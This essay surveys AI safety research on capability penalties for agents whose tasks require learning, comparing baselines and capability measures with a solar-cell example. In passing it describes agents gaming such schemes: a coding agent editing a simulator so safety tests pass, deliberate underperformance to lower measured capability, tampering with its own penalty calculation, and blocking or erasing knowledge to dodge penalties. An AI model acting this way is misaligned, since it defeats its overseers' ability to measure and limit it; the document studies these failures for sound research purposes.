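# Choosing baselines for capability penalties when learning is part of the task

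## What a capability penalty is and why learning complicates it

A capability penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent becomes more capable. The idea comes from AI safety research on how to let an agent do useful work without gaining more influence than the work needs. The penalty requires a baseline, an actual or hypothetical situation with which the designers compare the agent's present capability. Choosing a baseline is hard when the task requires learning, because the penalty then applies to something the designers asked for.

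In 2020, a reader raised this problem with Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, a way of limiting an agent's impact. Suppose someone asks an AI to invent a better solar cell, and the AI starts by reading a materials science textbook. If knowledge is power, is the reading a forbidden gain in power? Turner answered that it depends on how much power the plan gains compared with other plans, and that the agent prefers plans without unnecessary gains. He also pointed out in the same discussion that his scheme rules nothing out absolutely. The agent computes something like its task score minus a constant times its gain in power, so it can accept a small gain in power if that raises its task score enough.

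That is a sensible answer, but "compared with other plans" can mean several things. The other plan might be to do nothing, to produce the solar cell with the least reading needed, or to read whatever a human engineer would have read. The penalty for reading the textbook is different under each comparison. Researchers have written a good deal about penalties on side effects and power, but little about how such penalties should treat learning that the task requires.

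### The agent, its reward and the penalty

In this literature, an agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives a state (a description of the current situation), chooses an action, and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 100 two steps away is worth 81 now. One action, the no-op, stands for doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

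For tasks that involve learning, the state has to include what the agent knows. Otherwise it would not reflect what the agent learned from the textbook, and the designers would have nothing to compare.

Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline. The penalty weight $\beta$ converts units of deviation into units of reward. A designer can combine any baseline with any measure of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues separated the two to identify which bad behaviour comes from a poor baseline and which from a poor measure.

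Adapted to capability, the formula becomes

$$r_t - \beta \cdot \max(C_t - B_t,\ 0)$$

where $C_t$ is the agent's measured capability after step $t$ and $B_t$ is its capability in the baseline situation. The maximum with zero means that the agent pays for exceeding the baseline and earns no bonus for falling below it. What $C$ should measure is a problem of its own, and for now it is just a score.

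Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to show what $\beta$ does. An agent hurrying from one point to another may walk into a vase and break it, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both effects are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible effects would rule out the omelette as well as the accident. A penalty can discourage the accident and still allow the omelette, without anyone having to list which breakages are permitted. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so the penalty outweighs the gain from the shortcut, while the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs.

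Required learning, which the agent needs to do the task to the standard asked, is a lot like the eggs. Surplus learning, which goes beyond what the task requires, is like the vase. But two differences between learning and eggs cause problems. First, eggs are used up in one omelette, while knowledge of materials science stays with the agent after the solar cell is finished and is useful for many other purposes, which is why it counts as capability. Second, a cook knows roughly how many eggs to break, but the designers of the solar cell agent may not know beforehand how many chapters the invention will take.

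### Why penalise capability at all

Capability penalties grew out of penalties on side effects, which were meant to stop an agent from disrupting its surroundings, for example by breaking a vase, without requiring designers to name every possible disruption in advance. Krakovna and colleagues measured disruption by the states that the agent could no longer reach. Turner and his co-authors measured it by changes, across many goals, in attainable utility, which is the most reward an agent could obtain from a state for a given goal. Attainable utility falls when the agent breaks something that a goal depends on and rises when the agent acquires the means to pursue more goals, so a measure designed for side effects also detects gains in power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses both concerns. It investigates whether people can build smart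 agents that have limited impact and do not seek power of their own accord, even without fully solving the problem of aligning them with human interests. Turner ran his demonstrations in small gridworlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

There are two reasons to worry about agents gaining power. First, reward functions often miss what their designers want. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. An agent with a faulty reward and a lot of power could do much more damage. Second, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, including power, because these help with almost any goal.

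*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis a precise form. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest version, one situation confers at least as much power as another if it offers every option that the other offers. The agent's best available expected result is then at least as good in the more powerful situation. By this definition, almost all learning increases power or leaves it unchanged. Leaving aside the time spent, an agent that has read the textbook can still do everything it could do before, because it can act as if it had not read it. A penalty on power in this sense has no natural way to exempt learning, so the exemption has to come from the baseline or the weight.

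Not everyone accepts the step from "power is useful" to "agents will pursue it". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with many goals, the claim that many agents will pursue those things, and the much stronger claim that agents will pursue them to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the formal theorems establish the strong claim. A designer who doesn't expect disaster may still reasonably want a capability penalty, to keep an agent from gaining more than its task needs. But Thorstad's objection weakens the case for a very harsh penalty, because the less likely catastrophe is, the less useful work it makes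 sense to give up to guard against it.

Another argument for limiting capability does not start from power-seeking. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who cannot write down the true reward and gives the agent an approximation, called a proxy. The agent learns how its environment works and picks the policy that scores best on the proxy. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch any one failure of this kind. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a proxy that is safe for a fully informed agent to optimize would need to contain a prohibitive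 amount of information about the true reward, because it has to identify safe outcomes and enough alternatives in case the preferred ones are unattainable. The basic proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and they relax this only for outcomes that fall into known groups.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment is useless in this model, and harmless. Somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge lies a better result than either, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Take $P_0$, an even spread over the best policies that one could choose with no information, and let the agent choose its own distribution over policies, $P$, so as to maximise

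$$\lambda \cdot \text{(expected proxy reward under } P) - D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $P$ departs from $P_0$, so a small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to ignorance. (Here $\lambda$ multiplies the reward, so a larger value means a looser limit, the reverse of $\beta$.) The theorem is that, however few bits the designer can use to describe the true reward, there is some proxy that fits within that limit and some value of $\lambda$ for which the agent does better, by the true reward, than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some uninformed policies have a chance of turning out better than others.

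This is an existence result, so a designer can't learn from it which proxy to use or how to find $\lambda$. Its constraint ties the whole policy to an uninformed one, whereas a capability penalty penalizes growth above a baseline. Still, the result bears directly on the textbook. According to Marklund and colleagues, developers in practice limit capability by stopping training early or by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version, and both methods can be read as limits on how much the agent finds out about its environment. The solar cell task consists of finding things out. Marklund and colleagues grant that such limits also reduce the value an AI system can produce, and for a task that needs learning, they may eliminate it.

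### Four baselines and one example

Four baselines are worth considering for a task of this kind.

- The starting-state baseline is the capability the agent had at deployment.
- The inaction baseline is the capability the agent would have now had it done nothing since deployment.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, or stepwise baseline for short, is the capability the agent would have now had it done nothing in place of its last action.
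- The reference-learner baseline is the capability that a specified reference agent or plan would have gained while doing the same task, or in plainer words, what would have been learned anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines for side effects. The reference-learner baseline adds to these for tasks that need learning. It builds on their observation that "inaction" can mean following any fixed baseline policy, such as one that only takes no-ops. The reference learner replaces that idle policy with one that studies and does the task.

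The following example compares them using numbers made up for illustration. The solar cell agent runs for ten steps, and its capability starts at 20 units. A data feed adds 1 unit at every step, whatever the agent does. At step 2, the agent can read the textbook, which adds 15 units and is required for the task. If it has read the textbook, it collects a task reward of 100 at step 5. At step 3, it can also take a general course, which adds 30 units and raises the task reward to 120. Taking the course without reading the textbook earns no reward. Rewards are not discounted.

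| Capability after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 25 | 30 |
| Agent reads the textbook | 20 | 21 | 37 | 38 | 40 | 45 |
| Agent reads the textbook and takes the course | 20 | 21 | 37 | 68 | 70 | 75 |

A designer who wants a solar cell and little else would like the agent to read the textbook, leave the data feed alone and keep what it has learned. The course is surplus learning, since the agent can earn the reward of 100 without it. The course adds twice as much capability as the textbook for a fifth of the reward, so most designers with any reason to penalise capability would want the agent to skip it.

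A badly chosen penalty can lead the agent to interfere, which means blocking a change that would have happened without the agent, in order to lower the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it, because eating it would move the world away from its starting state. In the solar cell example, the agent would cut off the data feed.

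Offsetting means undoing an effect of one's own actions to lower the penalty. In another of their environments, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had never acted. The solar cell agent would offset by erasing the materials science it had learned once it had collected the reward at step 5. If its owner then wanted a second solar cell, the agent would have to learn the same material again.

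Stalling means delaying or avoiding useful learning to lower the penalty. Here, the agent would stall by leaving the textbook shut and giving up the reward of 100. A training experiment in *RLVP* (2026) shows the extreme case, though it penalized rule violations rather than capability. When training used only the penalty, with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every run, because a policy that accomplishes nothing also breaks no rules. Runs without the penalty kept making progress. The solar cell agent does have a reward for the outcome, so whether it stalls depends on how the 100 compares with the total penalty for having read the book.

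## Deciding what to measure as the agent's capability

In the solar cell example, reading the textbook added 15 units of capability. We get that number only if the measure responds to learning, and several proposed measures hardly do. If the agent scores almost the same before and after reading, the penalty for reading is close to zero under every baseline, and so is the penalty for the general course. Designers therefore need to choose the measure before they compare baselines.

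A smaller version of the example shows how much the measures differ. Suppose only one of two materials will make a working solar cell. The agent considers each equally likely to be the right one, and the textbook contains the answer. Reading takes one step and building a cell takes two. A working cell is worth 100, there are supplies for only one attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent plans to read and then build, the reward is three steps away and worth 72.9 now. Once it has read the book, the reward is two steps away and worth 81. If it builds without reading, it has a 50% chance of a reward worth 81, so the expected value is 40.5.

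### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an agent's effect on its own abilities through a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the one for the task. Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward for goal $i$ that the agent could obtain by taking action $a$ now and acting optimally for that goal afterwards, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The penalty is then divided by the sum of the no-op values, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

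This formula has a baseline built into it, the no-op. To get a measure that works with any baseline, a designer can take the attainable utility of the state itself and average it over the $n$ goals:

$$C(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \max_a Q_i(s,a)$$

Suppose one of the auxiliary goals is to build a working cell. Reading the textbook raises the agent's attainable utility for that goal from 72.9 to 81, only because the agent is now one step closer to finishing. The best plan for building a cell already included reading the book, so the earlier figure took into account what the agent would learn from it. With a discount factor of 0.996, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the gain shrinks from 8.1 to 0.4.

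A designer could make the time saved count for more by lowering the discount factor. But Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors in their gridworlds made the penalty for ordinary movement large, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

The choice of goals also affects what kinds of learning the measure can detect. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in a gridworld. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. But knowledge of materials science is more specialised than the ability to keep a crate out of a corner, and few random goals would depend on it. To detect that kind of learning, designers would have to choose goals that require it.

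Turner later proposed measuring attainable utility for the agent's own goal instead of for auxiliary goals. He worried that a clever agent might build a device that holds it back whenever it starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. Its measured capability would then stay flat while it became far better at achieving its own goal. If capability were measured on that goal, the agent could not use such a device without making the goal harder to achieve.

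For tasks that need learning, the own-goal measure, to the extent that it registers learning at all, counts required learning in full and surplus learning only as far as it helps with the task, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer wants. Most of what the general course teaches would go uncounted, because little of it helps with the solar cell. More generally, the measure also makes the penalty directly oppose the reward. Depending on the penalty weight, the agent may either do nothing useful or pursue its goal almost as if there were no penalty.

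### Reachability and empowerment

Instead of rewards, a designer can count the situations that the agent is able to bring about. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Averaging over the states $y$ gives a capability score. With a factor of 0.9, reading the textbook raises the reachability of a working cell from 0.729 to 0.81, which is again the time saved. With a factor of 1, reachability is just the probability of ever getting there under the best policy. That probability is 1 before and after reading, so the textbook doesn't register at all.

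Learning can even count as a loss of reachability. Because the state includes what the agent knows, an agent that reads a book and cannot forget it can never return to the states in which it hadn't read it. Krakovna and colleagues penalise losses of reachability. For a capability penalty, designers would have to count gains instead and define the target states by the outside world alone.

Empowerment, a related measure from information theory, is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. This is roughly how many bits of the future the agent could determine. In a predictable world where the agent can choose among eight outcomes, its empowerment is three bits. Turner and colleagues reject empowerment as a basis for side-effect penalties because it depends too much on how the designers encode the actions.

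Empowerment has another weakness when learning is involved, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows. It is defined as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including ways the agent doesn't know how to use. A visitor in front of an unlabelled control panel therefore has as much empowerment as the engineer who built it.

### Why an optimal agent already has what it can learn

These measures share the assumption that the agent will act optimally from now on. For any goal $i$ and any action $a$, attainable utility then obeys

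$$V_i(s) \geq R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The left side is the most the agent can expect from $s$, so no particular first action can lead to more. If the action earns no reward for goal $i$, expected attainable utility after the step is at most $V_i(s)/\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.9, 72.9 can rise to at most 81, which is exactly what the textbook achieves. No book within the agent's reach, however good, could do better on average.

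Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a closely related objection to Turner's work. Turner had described impact as a change in how much reward someone expects to be able to obtain. Shah pointed out that this expectation changes only when beliefs change, which requires something the agent did not fully predict. In a deterministic world, an optimal agent's beliefs never change as it carries out its plan, so by this definition it never has any impact, whatever it accumulates.

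Turner agreed. He said that in a world with chance events, an optimal agent may be lucky or unlucky but still has no impact on average. He thought something similar could be said about gaining power. In a sense, the agent "always had" the power, and the people watching come to realise it. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power".

Shah later narrowed his own claim. If power means attainable utility averaged over many goals, an agent with perfect beliefs can still lose power, for example by doing something irreversible. That fits the inequality above. When the agent takes an action that is bad for goal $i$, expected attainable utility for that goal falls, but no action can push it up by more than the time saved. (Comparing the agent with one that idles for a step gives a positive number for useful reading, but this is only the cost of a step's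 delay.)

The point about averages follows from the law of iterated expectations, which *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes as a consequence of probability theory. Someone who expects to see evidence for a belief must have an equal and opposite expectation of seeing evidence against it. If they expected their belief to grow stronger on balance, they should have strengthened it already.

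To apply this to attainable utility, let $G$ be the total undiscounted reward that the agent will collect over the whole run under its best plan, including any reward it has already received. Its current estimate is $\mathbb{E}[G]$. Now the agent opens the textbook, which may contain any of several things. For each possible content $o$, it has a probability $P(o)$ and the estimate it would then hold, $\mathbb{E}[G \mid o]$. Weighting the later estimates by their probabilities gives the present one:

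$$\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] = \mathbb{E}[G]$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the book describes a breakthrough, which would let the agent earn 300, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case the agent can earn 50. The estimate before reading is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 50 = 100. Afterwards it is either 300 or 50. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise of 200 and the possible fall of 50 both come to 40 and cancel out, so the agent expects to learn something but can't expect its estimate to go up on average.

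If a capability penalty counts only increases and its baseline is the estimate at the start, the agent is penalized for a rise of 200 one time in five and gets no credit the other four times. On average it is penalized for 40 units, although its expected capability hasn't changed. Reading a book with no surprises would incur no penalty. The penalty would therefore discourage reading whose results are uncertain, which is a poor incentive for an agent that designers have asked to invent something.

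Conservation holds only if the agent's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things it considers 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. It also assumes that the agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this idealisation with Alexei, a video game player who can hold an entire game in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to any inputs. New information helps him rule out games but never changes the way he thinks.

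A materials science textbook contains facts, such as which compounds break down in humid air, and methods, such as how to calculate the way electrons move through a crystal. An agent like Alexei could learn the facts from it, but would already have worked out the methods. Real agents learn a great deal from being shown a method, and an idealised measure omits this learning.

### Measuring what the agent can do now

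In the exchange with Shah, Turner suggested that people's intuitive sense of power concerns opportunities that are easy to exploit, such as those a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. That suggests measuring the agent's present performance, meaning what its current policy achieves with the knowledge it has now. To do this, designers give the agent a broad set of tests without access to the textbook and record how well it does.

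Another possibility is to calculate, from the agent's own beliefs, the reward it expects from the best plan it can see. If the plan may include further learning, the agent already plans to read the textbook and expects 72.9. Otherwise, it has to guess a material and expects 40.5. The table shows all of these measures for the example with two materials.

| Measure | Before reading | After reading | Gain | Gain with a factor of 0.996 |
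|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility for building a cell | 72.9 | 81 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Undiscounted reachability of a working cell, times 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward expected by the agent, further reading allowed | 72.9 | 81 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward expected by the agent, no further reading | 40.5 | 81 | 40.5 | 49.6 |
| Present performance, averaged over many such problems | 40.5 | 81 | 40.5 | 49.6 |

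With the higher discount factor, the textbook counts for about 125 times as much when the measure excludes further learning. Conservation doesn't prevent this, because it applies to successive forecasts of a single quantity. A test without further reading measures what the agent could do if it stopped learning at that moment, which is a different quantity each time. An agent can confidently expect that score to rise.

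The agent's own expectation and its present performance agree in the table only because the textbook is correct. If the book named the wrong material, the agent would still expect 81 after reading, and every cell it built would fail. Present performance would reflect the failure. It also doesn't require anyone to extract the agent's beliefs, so it is more practical for most designers.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a way of turning performance on many goals into one number. They want to measure the power of humans, so that an AI system can protect it, but nothing in the formula depends on the subject being human. For each possible goal $g$, they compute $C_g$, the discounted probability that the person attains it, using a model of how people really behave rather than how a perfect planner would. The person's power is then

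$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which gives reliable abilities more weight than unreliable ones. Suppose the solar cell agent can reliably achieve four of the designers' test goals. Its score, leaving out discounting, is 2 bits. After a first reading of the textbook, it also achieves four others half of the time, and its score rises to $\log_2 5$, about 2.3 bits. When it has mastered those four, its score is 3 bits.

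Heitzig and Potham also prove that, in a simple setting with $\zeta = 1$, their measure is at least as large as empowerment for a fully rational person. The result does not hold for people with limited rationality, because empowerment does not account for their limits. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Designers might also want to drop the logarithm, because it would make the penalty milder as the agent grew more capable. Four new skills add one bit to an agent that has four, but only about 0.14 bits to an agent that has 40.

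Measuring present performance also has drawbacks. The agent must be prevented from learning during the test, or its score will move back towards attainable utility. The tests must also cover a wide range of subjects, because tests on solar cells alone would miss most surplus learning. Finally, an agent can lower its score by underperforming on purpose, which would not lower a true measure of attainable utility.

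Shah had a more basic doubt about measures of this kind. Comparing an optimal agent's beliefs with some "dumber" set of beliefs can give a nonzero result, but then the penalty makes no use of the AI's understanding of its environment, and he expected the effect to vary a lot between environments. Attainable utility is also relevant to safety, because an agent that can acquire a dangerous skill in one unsupervised minute is hardly safer than an agent that already has it, even though the two would score very differently on present performance. If learning is that fast, designers will get more protection from controlling access to the material than from penalizing the agent after it has read it.

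### Where language-model agents keep what they learn

Most language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 have fixed weights (the numbers inside the model), so whatever an agent learns while working has to be stored somewhere else. It may write notes to a memory, save instructions or code in a skill file for later tasks, or build a tool. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) treat an agent's policy as depending on both the model and its prompt, which can include memories and the agent's reasoning so far. Unless the solar cell agent stores something from the textbook, it loses what it read once the text leaves its prompt.

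This makes present performance easier to measure. Designers can run the same model on the same tests with and without the stored material, and the difference in score is what the agent has gained by learning. (It also makes forgetting easy, since the agent only has to delete a file.)

Song and colleagues estimate what they call effective empowerment. Ordinary empowerment assumes the best possible choice of actions, whereas effective empowerment uses the actions that the agent really takes:

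$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_*$ is a state some random number of steps in the future, and $I$ measures how much the agent's action reveals about that state to someone who already knows the present one. To estimate $I$ from text, Song and colleagues convert observations and actions into vectors. They train one scoring function to match present observations with later ones, and another that also receives the action. Their estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could compute $I$ exactly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

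Memory increased these agents' measured power. When Song and colleagues let the agent see its last three responses instead of none, its effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. This was short-term memory, so designers can infer little from the result about notes or skill files that an agent keeps for months.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting had a larger effect. Effective empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi and from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld, even though the model had forgotten nothing. A designer who changed the prompt between two tests could easily mistake an effect this large for learning or forgetting, so the prompt, the time allowed and the available tools need to stay the same.

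The metric worked unevenly in more realistic settings. Empowerment correlated strongly with task reward on three of four types of website in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but showed no clear relationship with it on the shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that agents there were limited by their reasoning about prices rather than by their ability to navigate the site. Empowerment could easily miss the textbook's benefit for the same reason, because the textbook would improve the agent's reasoning about materials without giving it more control over web pages.

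Some high empowerment scores were misleading. On the Reddit tasks, 40% of the runs by one model, Qwen2.5-32B, went to real websites outside the test environment, which raised its empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service benchmark where the models passed only 3–7% of the retail tasks, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they generated invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages. Song and colleagues recommend using empowerment alongside measures of task success, which seems like the minimum for a capability penalty. Estimating empowerment also takes many runs. Their comparisons in the two games used 800 to 1,600, although half of the data was usually enough for a stable estimate. An agent that keeps learning would need new runs after each change, so the estimate suits occasional checks better than a penalty at every step.

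### Skills, the ability to learn, and resources

One of the experiments by Song and colleagues shows why designers should not put everything into a single score. They changed a shopping administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could work. GPT-4o with a memory of one step managed this in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o without memory and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, and the minus sign comes from the approximation.)

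The agent that logged in learned only a name and a password, but it gained a resource, access to the administration panel. An agent that reads the textbook gains a skill but no new access. An agent that works out a better way to study improves its ability to learn, which may not change its performance until it reads another book.

These gains need different treatment because the solar cell task requires knowledge of materials science but may not require an administrator's password. Designers can separate them by varying one thing at a time. They can measure skill by testing the agent with a standard account and standard tools. They can measure resources by giving a standard agent the access the real agent has acquired and recording how much more it can do. They can measure the ability to learn by giving the agent an unfamiliar subject and a fixed amount of study time, then comparing its scores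 before and after.

Some tools count as skills and others as resources. A program the agent wrote to predict how well a material absorbs light is a skill, because it stores something the agent worked out. A paid connection to a laboratory's equipment is a resource. If the designers combine skills and resources in one score, a penalty weight low enough to let the agent learn by reading may also be low enough to let it use the laboratory without permission.

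## Comparing with the starting state or with never having acted

Once designers can measure capability, the starting-state baseline is the easiest to set. For the solar cell agent, it is always 20 units. The inaction baseline takes more work, because designers have to estimate what an idle agent would know by now. Designers normally use both baselines with level penalties, which apply at every step while the agent's capability is above the baseline, so the two share several faults.

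### What the agent pays for

Let $C(s)$ be the agent's capability in state $s$, and let $s_0$ be the state at deployment. Krakovna and colleagues write $s_t^{(0)}$ for the state that the world would have reached at step $t$ if the agent had taken only no-ops. The starting-state and inaction baselines are then

$$B_t = C(s_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B_t = C\big(s_t^{(0)}\big)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the agent pays the sum of $\max(C_t - B_t, 0)$, multiplied by the penalty weight. If it gains $g$ units at step $k$ and keeps them to the end, that gain costs

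$$g \cdot (T - k + 1)$$

which is the size of the gain times the number of steps for which the agent has it. The textbook adds 15 units at step 2 of a ten-step run, so against the inaction baseline it costs 15 × 9 = 135 units. Against the starting state, the agent also pays for the data feed: 1 unit after the first step, 2 after the second, and so on up to 10. That adds 55 and brings the total to 190. An agent that did nothing at all would pay the same 55.

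The agent incurs the penalty of 55 whether or not it reads the book, so that penalty doesn't affect whether it reads. It matters only if the agent can affect the feed. The length of the run matters a great deal. If the designers kept the agent in service for 100 steps, the penalty for the same textbook would be 1,485 units.

The starting state has the advantage of being observable. Designers test the agent once and record the result, and nothing the agent later does or believes can change that result. The starting state also sets a fixed ceiling. If a safety team has approved the agent at 20 units and doesn't know how it would behave at 40, the team has reason to care about every unit above 20, including the ones from the feed.

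The inaction baseline penalizes the agent only for changes it caused. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world containing an AI with a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching it on. To give the second world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. An AI has low impact if the world is much as it would probably have been if the signal had failed. This baseline therefore does not penalize the agent for anything the feed would have taught it anyway.

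According to Turner and colleagues, a designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world was well arranged at the start, and one who uses inaction also assumes that the processes already under way are well arranged. For a capability penalty, a designer who chooses inaction therefore has to be content with both what the agent knew at deployment and whatever it will learn from the feed.

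### Estimating what an idle agent would know

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent that was never switched on differs slightly from one that is switched on but idle, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. The difference in the agent's own capability can be large. If the feed writes to the agent's memory only while the agent is running, an agent that nobody switched on will stay at 20 units, and the inaction baseline is then the same as the starting-state baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention in a footnote that people whose AI failed to start would probably try again. The baseline would then describe an agent that started late and read the textbook late. Designers who don't want to penalize learning from the feed should specify a baseline agent that is running,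 receives the feed and takes no actions.

If an agent keeps what it learns in files, a fairly direct way to estimate this baseline is to run a second copy that receives the same feed but takes only no-ops, and give it the same tests. The comparison is fair as long as the feed doesn't depend on what the working agent does. If a colleague explains more whenever the agent asks a question, the agent caused those extra explanations, and the idle copy would rightly miss them. But the copy would also miss any changes other people made to the feed because of the agent's work.

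Running a copy also helps when events are random. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine a person who walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. They want to compare the agent's effects with what was going to happen on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions, but they were unsure how to do this outside a simulation. Suppose the solar cell agent's feed has a 10% chance of delivering a special report worth 15 units. An average baseline would allow only 1.5 units for it. Whenever the report arrived, the agent would be penalized 13.5 units per step for something it hadn't done, and it could avoid that penalty by refusing delivery. An idle copy on the same feed receives the report whenever the agent does, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

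Lindner and colleagues tend toward the opposite view. In chaotic environments, any single version of what would have happened soon differs greatly from what did happen, so they suggest comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances. That makes sense for the weather, but it seems less pressing here because the two copies share a feed and the designers compare only their test scores.

The estimate should not come from the agent itself. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about an AI that calculates its own penalty and then modifies the part of itself that does the calculating. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this literature, add that an agent has an incentive to change its model of the world so that it "believes" its impact is low. A learning agent's estimate may shift even without deliberate manipulation, because its forecasts change as it reads. After finishing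 the textbook, it might conclude that the feed would eventually have covered most of the material. If it concluded that an idle agent would have learned 10 of the 15 units by step 2, the penalty for reading would fall from 135 to 45.

The inaction baseline can also be too low. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is sometimes disastrous, as when the agent is driving a car on a motorway. A milder version of this problem can affect capability. Suppose that, instead of a feed that adds 1 unit per step, the agent has knowledge that goes out of date by 1 unit per step unless it keeps up with the field. The idle agent falls from 20 units to 10. An agent that stays at 20 incurs a penalty of 55 units over the run for maintaining the capability it had at deployment. Measured against the starting state, it incurs no penalty, so that simpler baseline is fairer when capability needs upkeep.

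### Blocking the data feed

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent can avoid the 55-unit penalty for passive learning by cutting off the feed before the first delivery, whether or not it reads the textbook. Under the inaction baseline, an idle agent isn't penalized in the first place, so blocking the feed wouldn't lower its penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues formalize this contrast in their 2020 paper. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the penalty (or, in their version, a bonus). With the starting state as the baseline, the agent has this incentive, because doing nothing scores −55 before weighting and blocking the feed scores 0. The incentive disappears with the inaction baseline, since doing nothing then scores 0 and no policy can score higher under a penalty.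 Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with this baseline, their own reward also creates no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

The definition considers an agent with no task, so it leaves out something that matters for learning. An agent that has a task and reads the textbook is then 15 units above the inaction baseline. If it also cuts off the feed from the start, its score stays at 35 while the idle agent's score climbs to 30, so the gap shrinks from 13 units at step 2 to 5 units at step 10. Blocking the feed lowers the agent's total penalty from 135 units to 81, a reduction of 54, which is nearly as large as under the starting-state baseline.

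This happens because a single score allows a loss in one subject to pay for a gain in another. The agent could do the same with knowledge it had at deployment. If it had 15 units of French, it could delete them on the day it read the textbook, and under either baseline the book would then be free. Designers can prevent this by scoring each subject $k$ separately and charging only for the subjects in which the agent is above the baseline:

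$$\sum_k \max\big(C_t^{k} - B_t^{k},\ 0\big)$$

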